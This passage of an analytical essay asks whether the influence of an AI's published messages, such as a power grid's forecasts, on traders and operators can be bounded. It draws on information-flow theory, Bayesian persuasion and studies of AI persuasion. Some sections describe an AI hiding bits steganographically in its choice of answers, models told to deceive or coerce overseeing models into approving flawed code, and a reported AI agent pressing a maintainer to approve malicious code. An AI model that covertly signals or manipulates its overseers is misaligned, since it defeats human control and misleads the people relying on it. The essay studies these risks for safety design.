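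The emails never achieve this for any p much above one half, because whoever sent the last one thinks it probably got lost. A single broadcast can support coordination that 100 email confirmations could not, even if it sometimes fails to reach one of the owners. Suppose that on cold days the AI sends one alert, which reaches both owners 99% of the time and otherwise reaches only one, with each equally likely. An owner who receives it is more than 99% sure that the other has too, more than 99% sure that the other is equally sure, and so on. If both start whenever they receive an alert, each expects to earn $9,800 on a cold day.

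The engineers can check how a broadcast works without asking people what they believe, which partly answers the objection that nobody can measure beliefs. But the alert only makes coordination possible, and both owners could still ignore it. A broadcast could also coordinate a run on reserves just as well.

### Two false reports

Financial markets give some idea of how large and fast these reactions can be. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.9% within roughly three minutes, which removed some $136 billion from their market value. Prices recovered within minutes, once it was clear that the report was false.

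On 7 April 2025, share prices were already falling because of new American tariffs when a false headline spread through social media and financial news. It claimed that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, had said Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for every country except China. The S&P 500, which had been down as much as 4.7% that morning, jumped to a gain of 3.4%. The White House called the report fake news within about half an hour, the gain disappeared, and the index closed 0.2% lower.

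Neither case shows that a cascade took place. Many traders and trading programs read the same message at about the same time and may have acted on it without watching one another. The messages weren't sunspots either, because both would have affected companies' profits if true. The headline may not account for the whole swing in 2025. Still, if someone had used the 2013 fall as an upper limit on the effect of a false report, the 2025 rise would have exceeded it several times over.

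The quick recoveries fit the prediction that public information easily corrects a mistaken crowd. How reassuring that is depends on the norm, because a brief price swing has little energy but can have a high peak. The grid's specification limits the peak frequency deviation, so a correction after three minutes would come too late.

American exchanges have a collective limit that pauses trading across the market when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The fall in 2013 was far too small to trigger it, and the rule does not apply to sudden rises like the one in 2025.

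## The size of a message and the size of its effect

The false post that moved the S&P 500 in 2013 was about a dozen words long. If some measure of a text bounded how strongly people respond to it, the grid's engineers could use that measure to limit the AI's messages, much as the exchange limits each trader's megawatts. The obvious candidates are bits, edit distance and the distance between embeddings.

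### Three ways to measure a text

Bits measure how many different messages the sender could have sent. A choice between two messages takes one bit, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose the AI can publish only a green or a red light each morning, which is one bit. If the operators have a standing rule that a red light means disconnecting a city that uses 800 megawatts, that bit can cut electricity demand by 800 megawatts. A file of a million random digits contains more than three million bits but has no effect on demand, because nobody can do anything with it.

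The effect of a bit also depends on who receives it. If the light is red whenever a transmission line is down for repairs, a saboteur learns when to attack, but the engineer who scheduled the repairs learns nothing.

Edit distance is the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. "Reserves are now adequate" and "Reserves are not adequate" differ by one letter. Suppose traders buy nothing after the first sentence and 300 megawatts after the second. Their incremental gain is then at least 300 megawatts per letter. The gain is finite, unlike the threshold trader's, because two different texts are always at least one edit apart. But at that rate, rewriting a 2,000-character forecast could change purchases by 600,000 megawatts, 60 times the region's demand. Translating the forecast into French changes almost every word but has no effect on a trader who reads both languages.

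Embeddings deal with translation much better. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and developers train such models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. But a small difference in meaning can matter a lot to a particular reader. "Line 7 is down on Thursday" and "Line 9 is down on Thursday" will usually have very similar embeddings, although a factory on line 7 has to stop work only in the first case.

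The engineers could train a new embedding on data about how traders react, so that its distances match the effects. Those distances would be right for the readers in the data, given what they knew and could do at the time. But any measure that uses only the text stays the same when readers' knowledge or options change. If a saboteur later gets a key to the substation on line 7, the first sentence becomes far more dangerous while its embedding stays the same.

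### What a bit is worth to someone with a goal

Research on quantitative information flow, which studies how much a computer system reveals about its secrets, accounts for the reader's options. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes an adversary by how much she benefits from each possible guess about a secret. The paper calls this benefit a gain, but "payoff" avoids confusion with the gain of a system.

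Let π(x) be the probability that the secret is x, and C(y|x) the probability that the system sends message y if it is. Let g(w, x) be the payoff from action w, which is never negative. The best expected payoffs without and with the message are

V = max over w of Σ over x of π(x) g(w, x)

V′ = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ over x of π(x) C(y|x) g(w, x)]

Now let c(y) be the largest value of C(y|x) for any secret x. Putting c(y) in place of C(y|x) can't lower V′, because no payoff is negative. Since c(y) is the same for every secret, it then comes out of the inner sum, which leaves

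V′ ≤ V × Σ over y of c(y)

The base-2 logarithm of that last sum is the channel's min-capacity. A channel with a min-capacity of b bits can therefore multiply any non-negative expected payoff by at most 2ᵇ. With two possible messages, the sum is at most 2, so one bit can at most double the expected payoff.

Suppose a saboteur can cut one of the grid's ten main lines. Only one line would cause a blackout if cut, and it changes each week. If she guesses, she succeeds 10% of the time. If a light's colour shows whether the critical line is among the five in the north or the five in the south, she succeeds 20% of the time. For a blackout that costs $50 million, the expected damage rises from $5 million to $10 million. If the light is wrong one time in ten, c(y) is 0.9 for each colour, so her chance of success is 1.8 times what it was when she guessed, or 18%.

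This bounds the effect of a message whatever the saboteur's plan is. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops related measures for an adversary who may want to guess any function of the secret, even a partly random one. These measures suit engineers who don't know which part of a secret the adversary is after.

But the bound weakens as messages get longer. Ten bits allow a factor of 1,024. If a saboteur has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing an access code, five arbitrary letters are enough to give her the whole code.

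The bound also requires payoffs to be non-negative. Suppose a trader bets $100 at even odds on a shortage that has a 50% chance of happening. Her expected profit is zero. With one accurate bit about whether the shortage will happen, she makes $100, and the bound fails because no multiple of zero equals 100. Adding $100 to every payoff changes the two expected values to $100 and $200, and the bound holds again.

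The larger difficulty is the baseline, V, which is the best chance an uninformed person would have of bringing about the outcome if she were already trying to. For the saboteur that was 10%. An operator in the control room could black out the region this afternoon by opening the right switches, so his baseline is close to 100%, and a limit of twice that is no restriction. He doesn't do it because he doesn't want to. If a message convinced him that only an emergency shutdown could save the equipment, the chance of a blackout would jump from almost zero to almost 100%. The theorem would still hold, because it limits what a message can add to people's knowledge but not how far it can change their motives.

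### The prosecutor and the judge

A message can have a large effect even if the reader's motives stay the same and she gains nothing from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example, in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to be right, so she convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence she acquits everyone, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30%.

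The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its result honestly. His best choice is one that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, so the investigation incriminates those 30 and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows this, so when she sees incriminating evidence, she puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

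The judge is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, since she convicts the 30 who are guilty and acquits 40 who are innocent. She would also have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone, so the evidence doesn't make her more accurate. Its min-capacity is only about 0.65 bits, yet it raises the conviction rate from zero to 60%. This doesn't contradict Alvim and colleagues, because a judge who wanted only convictions could have convicted everyone without the evidence.

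The prosecutor can't do better than 60%, because the judge's average belief must equal her prior. If she expected the evidence to make her more suspicious on average, she should already have been more suspicious. The investigation sorts defendants into groups but doesn't change how many are guilty. If 60 of 100 defendants have a 50% chance of guilt and the other 40 have none, 30 are guilty, as before.

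More generally, if a reader acts only when her belief reaches q, then

probability that she acts ≤ prior / q

The highest probability with which a sender can persuade a reader to act is the reader's prior belief divided by the belief at which she acts. For the judge this is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. The trader from the first example of Bayesian persuasion thinks a shortage has a 20% chance and buys everything she can at 80%, so she can be persuaded to buy on at most one day in four. This limit holds for messages of any length. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender never needs more messages than the reader has actions, so one bit is enough when there are two actions.

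But this bound is not a norm, because it depends on the reader's prior and threshold and doesn't assign the message a size. If the judge's prior were 45%, the same investigator could get convictions in 90% of cases. The bound also limits only how often people act, whereas the grid's specification has to hold every day.

The model also has demanding assumptions. The sender can't distort the result or change the reader's payoffs, and the reader has to know how the sender produces the evidence. A judge who mistook the prosecutor's investigation for an accurate one would be certain of guilt in all 60 cases. *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post by an economist that applies the model to persuasive AI, adds that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. "Shortage" and "no shortage" may be enough for the grid, but the states are much harder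 to list for a chatbot, which can talk about anything.

### Readers who make mistakes

A wrong prior alone can break the bound of one day in four. Suppose the trader still thinks shortages occur on 20% of days, but they now occur on 60%. The AI issues a warning before every shortage and on one in 16 of the other days. The trader calculates that a warning means an 80% chance of a shortage, so she buys whenever she gets one. She expects warnings on 25% of days, but she gets them, and buys, on 62.5%.

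Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* gives the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder. If the two share a prior, no policy experiment raises the bureaucrat's effort on average, but if their priors differ, the politician may expect an experiment to raise it.

Readers may also update incorrectly. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the method Kamenica and Gentzkow use to find the sender's best strategy extends to a large class of updating rules. The method therefore still gives the engineers a limit on persuasion from a single message, provided they know which rule people follow. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) similarly assumes that the sender knows the rule, which is a reasonable worst case for a capable AI.

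The limit can change when the AI sends several messages. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study readers who under-react. Suppose the operators start with a 50% belief that a shortage is coming, and whenever they see new evidence they move only halfway from their current belief to the one it justifies. The AI publishes proof of whether a shortage is coming. If no shortage is coming, the AI publishes nothing more, and the operators' belief ends at 25%. If one is coming, the AI publishes the proof again, and their belief rises to 75% and then 87.5%. Their final belief, averaged over the two cases, is 56.25% instead of 50%, though everything the AI published was true. Repeating the proof of a shortage indefinitely brings the average close to 62.5%, and Azrieli and Das found a strategy that reaches about 63.5%. No strategy can bring it above 75%.

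Azrieli and Das also make such a reader the judge, with a 25% prior belief in guilt. A Bayesian judge would convict at most half of all defendants, while this one convicts only a third after a single investigation because she reacts too little to it. But she still has a 12.5% belief in guilt after a test that proves innocence, so the prosecutor can keep ordering tests that occasionally err until enough errors add up. They prove that he can't get convictions in more than 62.5% of cases, however long he continues. Under-reaction helps protect the judge from one message, but the limit they can prove for many messages is higher than the Bayesian limit.

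A different mistake, treating related sources as independent, removes the limit altogether. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) study it in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*. Suppose shortages occur on half of all days, and the AI publishes ten bulletins under different names. Before a shortage, all ten warn of it on one day in three, and only four do on the rest. On days without a shortage, the AI does the reverse, so each bulletin is right 60% of the time. A trader knows this rate but treats the bulletins as independent. When she counts four warnings and six denials, she puts the chance of a shortage at about 31%.

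She is therefore misled on two days out of three. The AI could mislead her on only one day in three with one bulletin, and on half of all days with three. As the number of bulletins grows, the share of days on which she is misled approaches 100%, and Levy and colleagues prove that the sender can produce almost any belief it wants in each situation. They call this a worst-case analysis because their reader notices no correlation between the bulletins. Someone who knew how the AI coordinated the bulletins could work out the truth from them every day.

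*Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2022) comes closest to a norm-bounded model of a reader. It assumes only that the reader's belief lies in some neighbourhood of the Bayesian one, however he arrived at it, and analyses a setting with linear and quadratic formulas. The same idea applies to the trader with a correct 20% prior. If her belief is always within 10 percentage points of the Bayesian one, it reaches 80% only when the Bayesian belief is at least 70%. She therefore buys on at most 20/70, or 29%, of days, up from a limit of 25% if she were exactly Bayesian.

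The bound still works when the error is small, but the neighbourhood has to be large enough to include real mistakes. On a misleading day before a shortage, the belief of the trader with ten bulletins is 69 points from that of a fully informed Bayesian. With a 69-point margin, the bound for the 20% trader exceeds 100%.

Some messages change how people interpret later evidence. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2022) describes a persuader who offers a decision-maker a model for interpreting upcoming news. The decision-maker adopts the model if it implies the right frequency for each kind of news. Traders might learn from the forecast that a quiet morning usually comes before a shortage. If this explanation implies the right frequency of quiet mornings, they could accept it, and the AI then needn't send anything on the day they react.

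### Leaving the AI one bit of choice

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have proposed limiting the message instead of the reader. Their proposal deals with steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks innocent. An AI can do this whenever it has several acceptable answers to choose from. For example, if it can round the set-points of 40 batteries up or down without affecting the grid's frequency, each set of instructions can hide 40 bits. A new set every four seconds could hide 864,000 bits a day.

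Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes verifying that a solution is correct and also the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it one bit of choice. Apart from what the answer itself reveals, an accomplice who watches the set-points can at most double her expected payoff each time.

Repeated use weakens this protection, because an AI that answers one question a day could send 365 bits a year by choosing when to decline. The engineers could prevent most of this by retiring the system after its first refusal, which leaves only 366 possible patterns in a year, or about 8.5 bits. They would also have to fix when answers appear, because the AI could signal through its speed or its energy use, as a commenter on Ammann's post pointed out.

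The proposal suits tasks with only one correct answer, such as arithmetic or listing a number's prime factors from smallest to largest. Dividing the grid's load among power plants at the lowest cost also has a unique solution if each plant's next megawatt always costs more than its last. If two plants have the same constant cost, there are many equally cheap solutions, and the engineers need a tie-break, such as using the lower-numbered plant first. Tie-breaks can give many other tasks a unique solution, but they may make the proof much harder. To show that a schedule works, the verifier only has to check that schedule, but to show that it is the first acceptable one on a list, the verifier also has to rule out every schedule before it.

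Written forecasts, building designs and computer programs usually have a vast number of acceptable versions. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, but nobody in the thread gave an estimate.

When uniqueness is too strict, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the AI's choice instead. This is risky if entropy has its usual meaning, the average number of bits per message. Suppose the AI gives the standard answer 99.9% of the time and otherwise reveals a 20-bit access code. The entropy is only about 0.03 bits, but a saboteur's chance of getting in rises from about one in a million to one in a thousand. A limit on min-capacity, or on the number of answers the AI can give, would rule this out.

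Even a single bit can do a lot of damage if people depend on it. If the operators have no other source of set-points and the AI declines to provide any on the coldest evening of the year, the grid could fail. With a simple backup controller ready to take over, the same refusal might only waste some fuel.

A unique answer can also be dangerous. The question "Which line would disconnect the most customers if someone cut it?" may have exactly one answer, which the AI has no power to change, but that answer could still help a saboteur. Proving that an answer is unique only limits what the AI can add to it, so people still have to decide which questions are safe to ask and who may see the results.

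The main benefit of the restriction is that the engineers have fewer cases to check. If the only possible outputs are an answer and a refusal, they can work out how the grid would respond to each, including the worst reaction they consider possible. They can't do this for every forecast of 2,000 characters. Replacing the prose with a table computed by a fixed formula would remove the AI's freedom to choose its words, but traders would still respond to the numbers, and the certificate would still need a limit on how much they buy.

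## Measured effects of AI persuasion

If nothing in the text itself limits how strongly people respond, the engineers could try to measure the response by showing people what an AI writes and recording how much their opinions or purchases change. Researchers have done this with tens of thousands of people, mostly on political questions.

### What one conversation does

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement on one of 707 political issues. The model then argued for a stance the researchers had chosen, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants in the average condition agreed with the model's stance 9.4 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.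 A 200-word message, which is more like the grid's morning forecast, moved people by about 7 points.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable product, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points. If the grid's engineers measured the effect of their AI's forecasts in March, an update in April could make the measurement obsolete. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

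The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, which were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors may have been a by-product, not a reason the models were persuasive, because telling a model to make up facts didn't make it more persuasive. Removing every false statement from the forecast might therefore leave much of its influence intact.

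*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders who earned bonuses for success. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours researching them. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the effects in points on the same kind of scale.

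| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with control | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

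These results rule out the assumption that an AI can influence a reader no more than a skilled human can, but they don't establish another upper limit.

### Counting claims

The experiments suggest that the number of checkable claims in a text is a better measure of its size than bits or edit distance. In the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the comparison with debaters, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of conversations.

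Hackenburg and colleagues also limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length. It then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So a limit on the AI's output, fixed in advance, reduced its influence on people. This is evidence against the strongest version of premise 3, that no such limit would have any systematic effect.

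But 0.3 points per claim is an average slope, and a certificate requires the maximum gain. Counting claims gives every claim the same weight, even though a forecast containing only the claim that the region's largest power plant has failed could set off more buying than one with 30 claims about wind speeds.

The measure also works less well for actions than for beliefs. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Instructing the models to provide information about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes, but it increased signatures the least, by 16.2 percentage points, compared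 with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

Across 15 combinations of models and instructions, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05), and a second experiment with eight strategies also found no significant correlation. So few combinations can't rule out a moderate correlation. Still, the grid's engineers would have to measure a forecast's effect on traders' purchases in megawatts, because they can't assume it is small just because the effect on traders' opinions is small.

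### An average is not a gain

Suppose an experiment finds that the AI's forecasts raise purchases by 90 megawatts on average, well within the grid's slack of 200 megawatts. This average is not enough to establish a gain, because a gain has to cover every message and person in the experiment.

An invented example shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose messages move opinion by 9 points on average, and their true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 1,000 independently drawn messages is then expected to beat the average by about 9.7 points, moving opinion by almost 19. The best of a million would beat the average by about 14.6. These figures assume a normal distribution, which puts no ceiling on a message's effect. Real effects might have a ceiling, or extreme messages might be more common than a normal distribution implies. We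 can't tell from a few hundred test messages, because hardly any of them would be extreme.

An AI that tries to persuade searches for strong messages. Hackenburg and colleagues built a small version of such a search in the 2025 study. At every turn, the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This added 2.3 points for two open-source models but only about 0.6 for models that large companies had already post-trained, perhaps because the company models' drafts were more alike. The researchers think a wider search would do better, since theirs only compared replies that followed the same strategy. They also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an average effect across people of 15.9 points instead of 9.4, and an average of 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start.

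Persuaders seem to vary much less than the messages in the invented example. In the comparison with debaters, the pooled standard deviation between human persuaders of the same type was about 0.7 points. If that figure held for a larger group with normally distributed abilities, the best of 1,000 would beat the average by only 2.3 points. However, each persuader's result is an average over several conversations, so it doesn't show how much their best and worst messages differ.

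Averaging over people is less of a problem for traders, because the grid's balance depends on their total purchases. It is more of a problem for the three or four operators in the control room. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move, and the operator on duty might be one of those who moved by 50.

The engineers could measure the largest effect of any message if there were only a few messages. Suppose they replaced the forecast with a menu of 20 fixed warnings and tested each one on a random sample of the region's traders. They could set an upper limit for each warning's average effect by adding 2.8 standard errors to the estimate, and be about 95% sure that none of the 20 true averages was above its limit. These limits would hold for those traders at that time, provided they react to the warnings in the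 market as they did in the test.

### When the reader is another AI

Many traders on modern markets are computer programs, and some may use language models. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo et al., 2026) measured how well language models influence one another. In three of its five settings, one model asks another to approve something that the rules require it to reject, such as code with a security flaw. Averaged over these three settings, instructing the first model to persuade raised the approval rate by 18.9 percentage points, instructing it to deceive raised the rate by 31.2, and instructing it to coerce raised the rate by 5.7.

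Part of each increase comes from persistence. The influencing model could send up to four messages and continue after a refusal, while comparison runs ended at the first decision. The categories also overlap, since 57% of conversations in the persuasion group contained a false claim even though the instructions forbade fabrication.

Threats were the least effective tactic. When the overseeing models rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. People can also resist pressure. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in one of its tests had pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer had refused.

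The average effect of persuasion can be far below the worst case. In another setting, two models work on a research problem, and one tries to divert the other into an unproductive direction. Averaged over 23 pairs of models, the attempt raised the rate of such diversions by 21 percentage points. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 faced a copy of itself, and close to zero for several other pairs. With around 150 runs per pair, chance can't explain a gap that wide. A limit set at the average would have been about a third of the largest measured effect, and an untested pair or a better argument could produce a still larger one.

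Engineers can restart a trading program from the same state thousands of times and search for the message that makes it buy most. In this respect, programs are easier to test than people, who remember earlier attempts. But the engineers need access to the program, and its owner can replace it overnight. Smith and colleagues tested only pairs, so their figures don't cover influence that spreads from one program to the next.

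### Whether people are near their limit

The invented distribution of messages sets no upper limit on how far opinions can move, although real opinion change is limited. Someone who already agrees at 95 out of 100 can move at most 5 points further toward agreement, and people also resist being told what to think. If today's models already produce most of the possible change, the measured averages might be close to the worst case.

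Some results fit this view. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 American presidential election. Chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate being promoted, but Kamala Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards Trump. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 Americans spoke for ten minutes with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. Democrats started with larger misconceptions about the other side than Republicans and corrected more of them. The small gains from larger models and personalisation also suggest that people, not models, are becoming the limiting factor.

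*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence of small effects. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, America and India discussed public policy, investments or dietary supplements with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to push them towards one option. The comparison group read cards that made a one-sided case. The groups did not differ significantly on four of the six tests of behaviour, including both on health. In one version of the health conversations, people who already leaned towards the supplement the model was promoting, or had no preference, were less likely than people who read the cards to become more convinced.

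The cards were persuasive too, so a null result here means that the AI did no better than a biased leaflet, not that it had no effect. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't set an upper limit on the effect. If the engineers estimated that a forecast adds 20 megawatts of purchases, with a margin of error of 60 either way, the result would not be significant, but a cautious certificate would have to allow for 80.

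Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, explicitly instructing the model to use them raised the share of replies containing one from 8.8% to 30.3% but did not significantly increase persuasion. Filtering out such tactics would therefore be a poor way to bound a text's effect. Participants in India also responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an upper bound measured in one population might not hold in another.

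How much people resist persuasion also depends on the subject. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, reports double-digit effects on a Massachusetts ballot measure, compared with about four points in the presidential race. Shoppers may be even easier to persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI models that steered shoppers to sponsored products had a persuasion rate of about 61%, which fell only to 55.5% when the researchers constrained the models. A trader's view of tomorrow's reserves is probably less fixed than her choice of president, although having money at stake gives her a reason to check what she reads.

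Changes in post-training and in the number of claims still shift people's views further, so it is hard to argue that persuasion has reached a ceiling. The only certain ceiling is the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 30 could move up to 70 points, far more than the average shift in any of these experiments. Like the grid's 10,000-megawatt ceiling, this limit is too high to be useful in a certificate.

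### Repeated conversations

Most experiments measure a single exchange, but operators and traders would read the AI's forecast every morning. The long-run effect depends on how much of one day's influence remains when the next forecast arrives.

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the debater and canvasser experiments again after five to ten months. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

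Other effects have lasted better, at least over two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), 400 people became more willing to doubt their own views after an AI-mediated conversation, and the increase showed no detectable decline over 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgment that were still present after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants.

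An effect that fades can still build up over repeated conversations. Suppose every conversation moves an operator by the same 10 points, and any shift decays at a constant proportional rate that leaves 40% after a month. The total shift then approaches 10 / (1 − r), where r is the fraction that survives until the next conversation and plays the same role as a loop gain.

| Conversations | Fraction that survives until the next | Eventual shift in points |
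| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly | 0.40 | 17 |
| Weekly | 0.81 | 52 |
| Daily | 0.97 | 332 |

A 100-point scale has no room for a shift of 332, so later conversations must eventually add less than the first. This drop may come almost at once if the AI only repeats its arguments, or after months if it keeps finding new ones. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) has data that could help answer it, from people who discussed the same topic with the same model in each of four weeks. Until someone knows where the build-up stops, engineers can't use a limit measured for one forecast to set a limit for a winter of forecasts.

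In these persuasion experiments, the researchers fixed the AI's stance in advance, so they could measure the AI's influence on people but not people's influence on the AI. In ordinary use, an AI may adapt to what its readers like to hear, which is a second way for influence to grow.

Suppose the grid AI learns from the operators' feedback. Each one-point rise in their confidence in the grid makes the AI's wording 0.8 points more confident, and each one-point rise in the wording raises their confidence by 0.5 points. The loop gain is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and an initial swing of 10 points, perhaps after a week of mild weather, grows to about 17. If the operators trusted the AI more and responded by 1.5 points instead of 0.5, the loop gain would be 1.2. The AI and the operators would then push each other towards one end of the scale, and the direction of a small initial swing would decide which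 end.

The persuasion experiments provide evidence only about the operators' average response to the AI, which is half of this loop. The engineers control the other half, which is the AI's response to the operators. If they stop the AI from learning from the operators' feedback and keep the operators' opinions out of its inputs, the loop gain is zero however much the operators trust the AI. Each forecast still has a one-way effect on the operators, and these effects can add up from one morning to the next.

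## When a worst-case guarantee says nothing

The bounds set by the end of the opinion scale and by the region's total demand were both too wide for a certificate. According to Premise 4, any bound wide enough to cover people's reactions will likewise make the guarantee vacuous.

### Too small and too large

An uncertainty set can be too small or too large. Suppose the engineers assume that reactions to the AI never exceed 150 megawatts, and they prove that the grid is safe. If traders can move 300 megawatts, the proof is still valid under its assumption, but it doesn't show that the real grid is safe.

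There are also two ways for a set to be too large. Suppose the engineers allow an enormous gain from the AI's messages to the traders' purchases, but no offset. An AI that publishes nothing then provokes no reaction and passes, but almost any other policy fails. If the engineers instead allow a reaction of 10,000 megawatts on any morning, whatever the AI publishes, then publishing nothing fails too.

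A useful set has to contain every reaction that can really happen, and each of those reactions has to fit within the 200 megawatts of slack. Premise 4 is therefore true of the grid if and only if the largest real reaction exceeds 200 megawatts.

A very wide set can still give a useful guarantee if something passes the test. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes such a test for showing that a virus can't infect people. It compares every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejects the DNA if any pair might let the virus in. This would also reject some gene therapies and drugs, but a manufacturer could still sell every DNA sequence that passed. The grid's engineers, however, have nothing they can use if even a blank page fails.

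### The largest reaction that feedback can handle

For one simple kind of system, mathematicians know exactly where "too large" begins. The system is

yₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ) + uₜ + wₜ₊₁

where y is the state, u is the controller's correction and w is noise of limited size. The function f is unknown. On the grid, y could be the imbalance between supply and demand in one hour, and f(y) the imbalance that traders would cause in the next hour if the AI did nothing.

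The Lipschitz constant of f, written L, is its incremental gain, so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

for every pair of states x and y. Xie and Guo, who solved the problem in 2000, used a more generous measure that allows a fixed extra amount c on the right-hand side. The threshold trader, for example, has an infinite incremental gain, but a c of 100 megawatts covers her completely, so her L in this measure is zero.

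Guo's *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* reviews the result that the critical value of L is 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. When L is below this value, a single feedback law can keep the state bounded for every possible f, but when L is at or above it, every feedback law fails for some f. A feedback law here is any rule that chooses the correction from past observations, so a cleverer AI or a faster computer wouldn't overcome this limit.

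A simple controller succeeds below the threshold. It finds the past state closest to the current one and assumes that f has the same value at both. It then picks the correction that would bring the next state to the middle of the range visited so far. Ignoring noise, its estimate of f is wrong by at most L times the distance between the two states.

Suppose the range now has width D, and the latest state extended it by a distance d. The nearest past state is then d away, so the next state can miss the middle by at most Ld. The middle is D/2 from either edge, so the next state can extend the range by at most

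next d = Ld − D/2

For the state to escape to infinity, the range has to keep growing. If it grows by the same factor z every time, then d is D(1 − 1/z) and the next d is D(z − 1). Putting these into the equation gives

L = z(z − 1/2) / (z − 1)

For z above 1, this has a minimum of 3/2 + √2, at z of about 1.71. If L is below that minimum, no growth factor can persist. Each extension becomes smaller relative to the range, until the state stops leaving it.

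Two examples show how the controller works. In the first, the imbalance without a correction would be 100 megawatts plus twice the current imbalance. In the second, it would be 100 megawatts plus three times the current imbalance. The AI doesn't know either rule and makes no correction in the first hour. The table gives the imbalance in megawatts.

| L | Start | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 5 |
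| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 250 | 425 | 563 | 556 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 350 | 925 | 2,188 | 4,881 |

When L is 2, the imbalance never exceeds 563 megawatts. The grid's specification allows only 400, but the theorem guarantees only that some bound exists, not that it meets the specification. When L is 3, the imbalance grows forever. A controller that assumed f was a straight line would handle both examples, but it would fail for some other f with an L of 3.

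An inactive AI could keep the state bounded if L were below 1, which is the incremental small-gain condition again. With learning, the grid can therefore tolerate a reaction almost three times as large.

### More dimensions and more people

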